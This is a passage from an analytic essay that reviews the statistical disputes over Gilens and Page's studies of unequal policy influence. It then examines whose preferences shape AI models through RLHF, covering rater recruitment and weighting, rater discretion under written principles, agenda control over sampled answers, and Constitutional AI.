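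The remaining candidate is control of the agenda, which these studies can't test well. Gilens chose to study policies instead of votes in Congress partly because many decisions happen before any vote. But his list contains only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, in the form they chose. Bartels, replying to Gilens in Boston Review, gives the example of George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut. Gilens treats it as a policy that majorities at every income level supported, and supporters did outnumber opponents, often by two to one. But most Americans would have preferred a smaller cut with more of the benefit going to ordinary taxpayers, and 40 percent told a survey the next year that they hadn't thought about the tax cut. Because a slope is calculated only from the proposals on the list, a group could have the same slope as everyone else and still rarely get what it wants, if nobody with the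 power to propose it does so.

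## Why the policy findings are disputed

Most critics of these studies use Gilens's own data. They object that Americans at different incomes want such similar policies that a regression can hardly isolate each group's influence. Support among the affluent correlates at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support among the middle class.

### What correlated preferences do to a regression

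An equation that includes two groups estimates each group's slope from the part of its support that the other group's support doesn't predict. If the correlation between the groups is r, that part is only 1 − r² of the variation, and the slope becomes less certain:

variance of the slope = variance if preferences were unrelated × 1 / (1 − r²)

When the correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.84, the variance of an estimated slope is 3.4 times as large as it would be if the preferences were uncorrelated. When the correlation is 0.94, the variance is 8.6 times as large, so the 1,779 proposals estimate the slope about as precisely as 207 proposals would with uncorrelated preferences.

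Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested whether this problem could explain Gilens and Page's finding that average citizens have almost no influence once the preferences of the affluent are included in the same equation. Bashir generated artificial data meant to resemble theirs, but set the true coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4 instead of the reported 0.03. In more than 20 percent of the artificial data sets, Gilens and Page's method still estimated the coefficient at 0.05 or less.

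Gilens reran Bashir's code and found two problems. The program calculated outcomes on a continuous scale, then converted them to yes or no, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. It also discarded about 95 percent of the data sets, keeping only those in which each group's separate relationship with policy resembled the real one. The coefficients in a joint equation depend on those separate relationships and on the correlations between groups, so the filter largely determined the result. Without these two steps, the method produced a near-zero estimate in fewer than 1 percent of data sets. Gilens added that correlated predictors make estimates less precise but don't bias them. He and Page had reported standard errors of 0.08, small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. Gilens's argument is stronger on this point.

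The correction for measurement error is harder to defend. Without it, the joint equation gives average citizens a coefficient of −0.93 and the affluent 1.66, which would mean that support from average citizens makes a policy much less likely to be adopted. Gilens and Page call these figures implausible and blame errors that affect several income groups at once. A poll's wording, for example, may raise measured support among both the middle class and the affluent.

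To estimate such errors, Gilens found 161 sets of similar questions that pollsters had asked within the same year. He compared how closely two income groups' answers moved together when both groups answered the same version of a question and when they answered different versions. He attributed the whole difference to shared error. For the middle class and the affluent, this error made up 17 percent of the covariance, and removing it lowers their correlation from 0.94 to 0.78.

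Enns argues that 17 percent is too high. Polls of different people differ by chance, opinions change between polls, and a new wording can reveal a real difference in preferences. One of Gilens's pairs asked about laws against violations of privacy. At every income level, support was 13 to 16 points lower when the law "could put companies out of business" than when it made violations a criminal offense. Respondents may have preferred the milder penalty.

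The size and type of correction matter a great deal, as Enns showed by applying different ones to Gilens and Page's equation.

| Correction | Average citizens (50th) | Affluent (90th) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| Error shared between income groups (Gilens and Page) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error in each group's measure | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 |

Random error and shared error are different problems, so the third row isn't a competing estimate of the same quantity. But in each of the first three rows, the two coefficients add up to between 0.7 and 0.8. The data show fairly clearly that policies are more likely to pass when both groups' support rises together, but how much of this association the equation attributes to each group depends on a technical choice.

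Enns also tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections for shared error, in an equation with all three income groups. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle class had a significant positive slope. The share rises to 56 percent if it includes results with a significant negative slope, which Gilens would reject as implausible. These results undermine confidence in the estimate of 0.03, though they don't establish that the middle class has influence.

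### Who wins when majorities disagree

A simpler approach than regression is to count how often each group gets the policy it wants. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent agreed on 89.6 percent of Gilens's proposals and disagreed on only 185.

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the middle class in favor | 20 | 58 |
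| Only the affluent in favor | 40 | 67 |

The affluent got their way on 98 of the 185 proposals (53 percent) and the middle class on 87 (47 percent), a difference that could easily arise by chance. Bashir also found that 47 percent figure and concluded that it contradicts the popular summary of Gilens and Page, that the elite almost always wins.

The win rate does contradict that summary, but it measures how often outcomes matched a group's preferences, which is a poor guide to the group's influence. If the government had chosen the 60 proposals it adopted at random from the 185, the middle class would have won about 53 percent of the time without any influence, because it opposed more of the proposals than it favored and most proposals fail. Its actual win rate was slightly lower. Adoption rates distinguish the groups better. The government adopted 37 percent of the proposals that only the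 affluent favored and 26 percent of those that only the middle class favored, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

The poor did worse. Proposals with majority support only among the poor passed 19 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for proposals that no group's majority favored. Proposals that the poor and the middle class favored but the affluent opposed passed 20 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those that the affluent favored but both other groups opposed. The 24 percent comes from 546 proposals, but the other rates are rough because each comes from between 54 and 91.

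Counting majorities also ignores their size. A 2016 article in Washington Monthly repeats a point from Gilens's book that, because the American system favors the status quo, a policy with 75 percent support has better prospects than one with 51 percent, though a majority wants both. Figures from Branham and colleagues support this. When majorities of both the affluent and the middle class were in favor, the government adopted 44 percent of the proposals that the affluent favored more strongly and 35 percent of those that the middle class favored more strongly. When both majorities were opposed, it adopted 28 percent of the proposals that the affluent opposed less strongly than the middle class did, and 17 percent of those that the affluent opposed more strongly.

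Branham and colleagues argue that Gilens and Page's result comes mainly from cases in which the groups agree on the answer but differ in enthusiasm. When they ran the regressions on just the 185 proposals where the groups disagreed, they could not tell whether either group's support made any difference. But that sample is too small for this unclear result to be evidence of equal influence.

Even the full list contains fewer separate decisions than it appears to. Bashir notes that at least nine questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as a win for the affluent, even though Congress approved the agreement only once. Bashir also notes that the measures in Gilens and Page's joint equation together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. A group could have the largest coefficient and still be far from dominating policy.

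### Coincidental representation

In 2015 Enns argued that unequal influence, if it exists, would do the middle class little harm, because two groups can differ in their support for every policy and still rank the policies in the same order. For example, 72 percent of the middle class and 60 percent of the affluent might want more money for schools, while 52 percent of the middle class and 40 percent of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both policies, but a government that followed either group would be more likely to increase school funding than to raise the minimum wage.

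Enns then calculated each proposal's chance of adoption in an imaginary country where the affluent had no influence and the middle class had all the influence that Gilens attributes to the affluent. Even on proposals where the groups were more than 10 points apart, about two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the old ones. In a similar exercise for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, whose opinions differ far more, only about a quarter did.

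Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he had always distinguished influence from congruence. He and Page had written that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but as "coincident beneficiaries" of other people's influence. Gilens also denied that policy matched middle-class wishes closely enough to satisfy the middle class, since the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison uses only 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have changed, or 1.1 percent of all proposals.

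Twenty outcomes barely change how well policy matches what the middle class wants. They don't bear on Gilens's objection that the middle class would be powerless if it came to want different things from the affluent. The two partisan groups show how quickly coincidental representation fails once preferences diverge.

### How preference gaps can mislead

Gilens's most striking evidence that the poor are powerless came from proposals on which their preferences differed from those of the affluent by more than 10 points. For these proposals, he estimated a slope of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. In May 2026, Enns argued that selecting these proposals had produced the contrast.

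A small example shows how much such a selection can change a slope. It is adapted from a reader's comment on statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?* (2026). Groups A and B have opinions on four proposals, and the government either averages the two groups' support or follows B alone.

| Support in A | Support in B | Chance of adoption if the government averages | Chance of adoption if it follows B |
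|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the government averages, each group's slope is 0.69 on all four proposals and 0 on the two where the groups differ. If the government follows B alone, A's slope is still 0.38 on all four proposals, and it is −1 on the two with a gap. All of A's slopes follow from one formula:

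A's slope = A's influence + B's influence × k

The term k is how much B's support rises, on average, for each extra point of support in A. It is 0.38 across all four proposals but −1 across the two with a gap, because B's support falls there by as much as A's rises. When the government averages the two groups' support, each group's influence is 0.5, so A's slope on those two proposals is 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5), or 0. A researcher who looked only at those two would conclude that the government ignores A, although it gives both groups equal weight.

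Real preference gaps are less extreme. On the 723 proposals where the poor and the affluent were more than 10 points apart, the two groups' support still correlated at 0.60. Enns finds a different distortion in those data, Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

Dividing the 723 proposals into those the affluent favored more and those the poor favored more shows how it arises. Within each group, proposals with more support among the poor were likelier to pass. But at any given level of support among the poor, the proposals the affluent favored more were likelier to pass. These proposals also tended to have less support among the poor, partly because of the 10-point rule. Support among the poor must be below 90 percent when support among the affluent is more than 10 points higher, and above 10 percent when support among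 the affluent is more than 10 points lower.

Combining the sets therefore mixes proposals that had little support among the poor but a better chance of adoption with proposals that had more support among the poor but a lower chance. Enns estimates that a proposal that 30 percent of the poor favored had about a 38 percent chance of adoption if the affluent supported it more than the poor did. A proposal that 70 percent of the poor favored had about a 25 percent chance if the poor supported it more. This difference between the sets cancels the upward trend within each, so the slope for the poor comes out near zero. Among the affluent, the set with the better chance of adoption also had more support, so combining the sets makes their slope steeper. The affluent were also more often the more supportive group, which made the sets unequal in size and added to the distortion.

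Enns tested this explanation on 1,000 artificial data sets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as Gilens's data. In each one, support from the poor and support from the affluent had the same effect on adoption, a slope of 0.164. Proposals that the affluent favored more also received a fixed boost, to reproduce the difference between the two sets. When applied to the artificial data, Gilens's method produced a typical slope of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data.

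Adding a variable that marks which group is keener removes the paradox. In the real data, this raised the slope for the poor from 0.02 to 0.33 and lowered the slope for the affluent from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns reached a similar result by discarding proposals until support had the same distribution in both sets, which gave 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The evidence for the middle class is weaker. Marking the keener group raised the middle-class slope from −0.01 to 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Discarding proposals raised it to 0.66.

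The problem also affects comparisons by gender and party. Mathisen (2024) used a preference gap to compare men and women and found that policy moved against women's wishes, with a slope of −0.22. Once Enns accounted for which group favored each policy more, the slope for women was 0.38. A similar analysis of political parties would suggest that federal policy ignored Democrats for two decades, but that result also disappears after the correction.

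The corrected slopes do not prove that policy responds to rich and poor alike. Enns shows this using artificial data in which only one group has any effect.

| True slopes | Corrected estimate for the poor | Corrected estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Poor 0.164, affluent 0.164 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Poor 0, affluent 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Poor 0.33, affluent 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The corrected method gives nearly the same answer in all three cases. Each equation includes only one income group, so its slope also reflects the other group's influence, just as A's slope was 0.38 when the government followed B alone. The corrected method can therefore show influence where there is none, while Gilens's original method can miss real influence. Enns concludes that these data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

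### Whether the intercept is itself the inequality

The simulation gives both groups the same slope but adds a boost whenever the affluent support a proposal more than the poor do, and many people would call that boost inequality. The proposal's prospects suddenly improve when support among the affluent rises from just below the level among the poor to just above it, and they get worse when support among the poor overtakes support among the affluent. If the boost is a response to what the affluent want, the groups don't have equal influence, despite their equal slopes.

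Gelman put a version of this objection to Enns, asking whether Gilens's conclusions were so wrong if proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent prefer them more than others do. Enns answered that even if this gives the affluent an advantage, it works through the intercept, while Gilens and most other researchers had made claims about the slope. Enns also doubts that it is an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. This gap gave the cut better prospects than its low support would suggest, but about 83 percent of the affluent didn't want it.

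The Medicare example is a reason to doubt that the affluent benefit from every such boost. It doesn't settle whether they cause it, because a group can influence a decision and still dislike the result. On the question of causes, Enns argues that politicians don't have data on how income groups' opinions differ, and that if they did, they would look for policies with broad support across groups. But a government could produce the pattern without measuring how opinions differ. If it gave the affluent more weight, then of two proposals equally popular with the poor, the one the affluent liked better would pass more often.

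Extra weight for the affluent can't be the whole explanation, though. Enns's equation for the affluent implies that a proposal with 50 percent support among them had about a 38 percent chance of adoption if the poor supported it less than they did, and about a 24 percent chance if the poor supported it more. If policymakers had followed only the affluent, the two chances would have been equal. If they had also given the poor any positive weight, the second chance would have been higher. Something else must have held back the proposals that the poor favored more than the affluent did.

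Enns takes up Robert Erikson's suggestion that such policies face a more difficult political environment. Organized interests, the very rich, politicians' own opinions or obstacles to new legislation could work against them. Any of these might be unjust to the poor, but none would mean that people at the 90th percentile control policy. Gelman mentions another way policy could match richer voters' views without responding to them. In earlier research on American states, he and his colleagues found the differences between Republican and Democratic states followed the opinions of upper-income voters much more closely than those of lower-income voters.

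Researchers can also reach different conclusions about whom policy favors, depending on whether they measure its level or changes in it. In the WEALTHPOL summary, Elkjær describes research with Torben Iversen in which changes in redistributive policy followed the preferences of the affluent, while the long-run level of redistribution matched the interests of the middle class.

By the end of their exchange, Gelman and Enns differed mostly over how the public had understood the original studies. Gelman thinks people always took headlines about rich people's power to mean that the rich have more influence than others, which he still finds obvious. Enns replies that many commentators took literally the finding that ordinary citizens have no influence, which would make their political action pointless. The statistical evidence supports Enns in rejecting the claim of zero influence, but it doesn't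 settle whether the rich have more influence than others. Enns thanks Gilens for comments on the paper, though neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply.

### The very rich and the public as a whole

The data are even less informative about the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Such households could still serve as a proxy for the millionaires and billionaires who Page and Gilens suspect have much of the influence, if the two groups held similar opinions.

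Enns tested whether the affluent can serve as a proxy for the very rich, using a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, support among these people had a correlation of 0.67 with support among the general public, whose opinions in Gilens's data are almost identical to those of the middle class. Since the correlation between the middle class and the affluent is 0.94, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be at most about 0.88. The affluent's opinions are therefore closer to those of the middle class than to those of multimillionaires, and Enns concludes that the affluent can't serve as a proxy for the very rich.

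The calculation combines correlations from different lists of questions, so the limit is approximate. It also doesn't rule out Page and Gilens's suspicion. The influence of the very rich can show up in the affluent's slope as long as the affluent's preferences are closer than the middle class's to those of the very rich, and a correlation between 0.67 and 0.88 would be enough. Testing the suspicion would require measuring what the very rich want on the same proposals.

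Enns suggests that Gilens's data may be best used to compare the public as a single group with organized interests. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business coefficients is not statistically significant. The two can be estimated separately because the positions of the public and business groups have a correlation of only −0.07.

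The result is hard to reconcile with a government that listens only to business lobbies. But it can't show which part of the public influences policy, because the general public's support has a correlation of 0.99 with that of the middle class and 0.95 with that of both the poor and the affluent. If policymakers paid attention only to the affluent, the public as a whole would still appear to have a large effect.

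### Checks for a study of group influence

These disputes suggest some checks for any study that claims one group has more influence than another, whether over laws or over AI models:

- Report how strongly the groups' preferences correlate in the data actually analyzed, and how much that correlation widens the margins of error. Selecting disagreements may lower the correlation without removing it.
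- Test the method on artificial data in which the groups have equal influence, and then on data in which only one of them has any. If the estimates come out the same, the method can't answer the question.
- If the study keeps only items on which groups differ, split them by which group is keener. Compare the slope within each set with the slope for both sets together, and treat a difference in intercepts as a finding that needs its own explanation.
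- Repeat the analysis with other plausible corrections for measurement error and other definitions of disagreement. A conclusion that holds under only one of them is weak.
- Compare each group's success with what it would achieve if its preferences had no effect. A group that usually prefers the status quo will win often wherever change is rare.
- Count independent decisions. Nine questions about one trade agreement provide much less information than nine separate agreements.
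- Measure the group named in the conclusion. Schoolteachers can't stand in for billionaires, and one set of raters may not represent everyone who shares their nationality or politics.
- Include other influences on the outcome, such as organized interests or a developer's rules, and ask who chose the items on the list.
- Where possible, measure counterfactual influence directly with an experiment.

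## Who rates, what they are told and what they choose between

Before a developer combines ratings, it has to hire raters, tell them what to look for, and give them prompts and answers to judge. Each of these decisions can favor some people's preferences over others'. Two papers from early 2022, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, describe these decisions in unusual detail.

### A few dozen people

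Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers reviewed these people's conversations, mainly for sophistication and variety, and kept working with those who did well. They also tried a broader, international group, whose data seemed worse in spot checks, but they didn't study the difference systematically.

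For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI first tested applicants on how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely show whether another contractor would have chosen differently.

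Screening for agreement makes it harder to say whose preferences shaped the reward model. The contractors' choices did shape it, but applicants who disagreed too often with the researchers were less likely to be hired. Anthropic did not screen this way, and its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Anthropic's researchers also gave every comparison the same weight, so raters who submit more comparisons have more influence. Suppose ten raters compare warm and brisk replies to nervous speakers. Two work full time, submit 400 comparisons each and always pick the brisk reply. The other eight submit 25 each and always pick the warm one. The brisk reply wins 800 of 1,000 comparisons, although 80 percent of the raters prefer the warm one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the brisk reply scores 1.4 points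 higher. If both replies were equally likely before training and the penalty strength β is 1, the trained model gives the brisk reply 80 percent of the time.

The real imbalance may have been about as large. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in the data Anthropic released. If the top 20 people also supplied 80 percent of those comparisons, they made about 6,800 each, while the others made roughly 360 each.

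OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI's formula averages over the pairs from each prompt, so a longer ranking counts no more than a shorter one. Contractors who ranked answers to more prompts still counted for more.

Raters who submit more ratings than others change the model only if their preferences differ from everyone else's. OpenAI ran two relevant tests. It hired more people from the same vendors, without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. It also divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' ratings and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The models predicted 69.6 percent of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose ratings were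 in the training data.

Swapping one contractor for another would therefore have changed little. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so most people would probably have preferred InstructGPT, whatever their values. All of these raters also came through the same two vendors, so the tests provide little evidence about people neither vendor would have recruited.

### What developers disclose now

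Outsiders know less about today's raters. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent release.

Developers usually buy ratings from specialist vendors. In Lambert's account, a contract worth about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on long, detailed instructions, the vendor delivers ratings weekly, and the buyer uses the early batches to correct misunderstandings. Buyers expect to discard more data from these batches than from later ones because of poor quality. Since buyers decide what counts as poor quality, they can discard preferences as well as mistakes.

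Lambert's list of open questions includes who the raters are, whether they are diverse, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. So for the leading models, outsiders can't calculate even a group's share of the data, which is the easiest measure of influence to obtain.

Meta has published one dataset, Community Alignment, with much fuller information. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, and pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Meta released the data for research, so these figures don't show who rates answers for its commercial products.

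Developers can also collect ratings from ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies may train on these ratings, and others may use them only to compare models. Users have an advantage over hired raters because they know what they meant by their own questions, but they select themselves. People who never use the product or who ignore the buttons contribute nothing, and people who leave because they dislike the answers stop contributing. Heavy users get more chances to respond than occasional ones.

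Users also have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find those who do. The developer shows each user pairs of replies in which one comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's reply is

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70 percent of the time and someone clicking at random picks it 50 percent of the time. The developer estimates η from each user's history and trains only on the ratings of users who score high enough.

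Cai and Li test a version in which μ is the same for everyone, and they suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few dozen examples. Using the same μ for everyone makes unusual taste look like carelessness. A careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style half the time gets an η of zero, and the developer discards that user's ratings. Cai and Li suggest clustering users when their prompts differ. Clustering by taste might also help, but the developer would still have to decide which clusters to keep.

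### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

The InstructGPT paper has a section, "Who are we aligning to?", that lists the people whose preferences shaped the model, starting with the contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The contractors were paid, followed their employer's instructions, and did not know why a customer had sent a given prompt.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The instructions probably affected the finished model in ways its users could notice. InstructGPT tended to hedge, even on simple questions with a clear answer, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. When a request could cause harm, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness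 and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore rate the same answer differently depending on the stage.

OpenAI's customers chose most of the topics. Contractors wrote prompts for the earliest version, but most later prompts came from customers trying out models on OpenAI's website. The final reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts. Over 96 percent of the data was in English. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one account, which kept a few heavy users from dominating. The researchers noted that customers' interests can differ from those of their own users. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site for as long as possible.

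The last group is the customers with access, whom OpenAI admitted from a waitlist for most of the project. The waitlist's first members were OpenAI employees, "biasing the ultimate group toward our own networks". The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

These groups influenced the model in different ways, so counting ratings would show only the contractors' influence. If every customer had been a law firm, the same contractors with the same tastes would have produced a different model.

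### What written principles leave to raters

Instructions can't settle every comparison. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call raters' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion". They borrow the idea from law, where judges have to apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. They distinguish three situations that can arise when comparing two answers against a list of principles.

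| Situation | What the principles favor | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other | Nothing, if the rater follows the principles |
| Conflict | Some principles favor one answer and some the other | Which principles win |
| Indifference | No principle favors either answer | Everything |

Suppose a user asks for medical help, and a rater must choose between an answer that recommends taking an aspirin and one that recommends seeing a doctor. The first fits a principle of being helpful, and the second fits a principle of referring people to experts. In picking an answer, the rater also chooses between the principles, knowingly or not.

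Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public sets of safety comparisons, Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Raters have discretion when principles conflict or favor neither answer, so these principles left at least that share of the decisions to the raters.

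When the principles agreed on an answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Calling such choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do, is too strong, because the raters had never seen these 21 principles and the consensus was only GPT-4o's reading of them. GPT-4o's own choices went against that consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but DeepSeek-V3's did so 15.6 percent of the time in Anthropic's data. Some of the raters' choices against the consensus therefore reflect disagreement with GPT-4o, and some surely reflect carelessness.

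How raters used their freedom is clearer where values conflicted. In Anthropic's data, they tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty over being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech. These priorities fit a task about avoiding harm, but they came from many individual choices by crowdworkers, whom Anthropic had told largely to use their own intuitions.

These priorities may not have reached the finished models. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed, then compared rankings by the share of pairs they ordered differently. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data differed from the human ranking on 14 and 21 percent of pairs. Two language models then trained with those reward models differed on 71 and 44 percent, slightly more than before the training. Both language models were small, and the researchers tested them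 by asking them to choose between answers, not by examining what they wrote. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat influence over a reward model as influence over the finished model.

It is also impossible to tell from a rating why the rater gave it. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the judgment that settles a conflict may come from the instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the method of combining ratings. For example, a rater could choose the answer that recommends seeing a doctor because they trust experts or because their employer forbids medical advice.

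### Who chooses the options

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions to ask and which options to offer. Leaders who control a legislature's calendar can stop a bill that most members support by never holding a vote on it. They can also offer only the versions of a bill that they like. The 2001 tax cut, for example, had majority support, though most Americans would have preferred a smaller one.

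Raters usually choose between answers that developers have sampled from the model in training. Lambert explains that ratings work best when the answers come from that model or a closely related one. If the model gives a certain kind of answer once in 100 attempts, that kind appears in only about 4 percent of sets of four, so raters who would strongly prefer it rarely get the chance to choose it.

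Earlier raters can also limit what later raters choose between. For about 54,000 of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022, a model drafted several replies, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the first batch of ratings selected which ones to show raters. Later raters were therefore less likely to see the kinds of replies that the first raters disliked.

Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow the options are. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as the Community Alignment dataset. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between those values. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

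The analysis used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression. Each answer scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 1 at the secular or self-expression end and 0.5 if balanced, and a person's score was the average for the answers they chose. In every country, people's scores centered on the middle but spread in all directions.

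The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

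The design somewhat exaggerates the contrast between people and models. People chose from answers that the researchers had deliberately made different, while models could write anything. Each person's score also rests on few choices, perhaps seven per dimension. Someone choosing at random among the three selected answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle, so part of the spread in people's scores is noise. The design doesn't explain why the models lean the same way.

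When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in 15 percent of cases and survival values in 30 percent, on average. They then used prompts from the PRISM dataset to test whether a model could learn any of the four values from answers sampled this way. GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the answer closer to one selected value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices with several methods, including DPO. The trained models beat the originals on that value about half the time, roughly what chance would give. The result was no better when the answers came from 21 different models.

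In this experiment, one imaginary group supplied every rating and always wanted the same thing. It still had almost no influence, because the answers it compared hardly differed on the value it cared about.

Prompting a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent. Models trained on ratings of these more varied answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o supplied the ratings and judged the results. It made mistakes, but it did so in every version of the experiment, so the gain came from the more varied answers.

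Answers that a model rarely gives before RLHF are at a further disadvantage after the rating stage. In the exact solution for RLHF, an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a model starts out a thousand times likelier to give a grieving user a secular reply than a religious one. If β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1, the religious reply needs a reward 6.9 points higher to become equally likely, which corresponds to 99.9 percent of raters preferring it. If β is 0.1, it needs only two-thirds of raters. The disadvantage may be greater in practice, because reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model writes it during training.

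Agenda control over models differs from the political kind in two ways. First, it can happen without anyone intending it. A developer that samples answers from its own model in the usual way gets whatever the model tends to write, so religious answers can be missing even if nobody opposes them. Second, it is easy to test, because a researcher can add the missing options and train again. A political scientist can ask the public about bills that never reached a vote, but can't make Congress vote on them.

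### What else steers models in 2026

Human ratings are now one of several sources of guidance in post-training. The 2024 open recipe Tülu 3, from a group that included Lambert, used about a million mostly AI-generated examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek's R1 recipe relied much more on checkable reasoning problems and added reward models for general preferences at the end.

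In several recent recipes, developers train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. People's ratings may influence some of these specialists but not others.

AI has largely replaced people in writing example answers, but it is less clear how far it has replaced them in providing preference data. Academic studies often find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage and don't publish how much of it they use. Lambert describes human ratings as noisier than AI ratings but less biased, and says the biases in AI ratings can affect the model systematically.

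Written principles can replace raters in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle drawn at random from a list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks train a reward model just as human choices would. When principles conflict, the one drawn decides that comparison. If a list has three principles that favor caution and one that favors frankness, the model will pick the more cautious answer in most comparisons where the two values conflict. Whoever writes the list can therefore give a value more weight by stating it several times, much as raters gain weight by rating more.

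OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a statement of how it intends its models to behave, and has trained reasoning models to consult its written safety policies. Developers also use rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers to a particular prompt. One rubric, for a request to suggest five mysterious artifacts for a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artifacts from different cultures and includes engaging language as a criterion. An AI model usually writes the rubric, and another can grade the answers.

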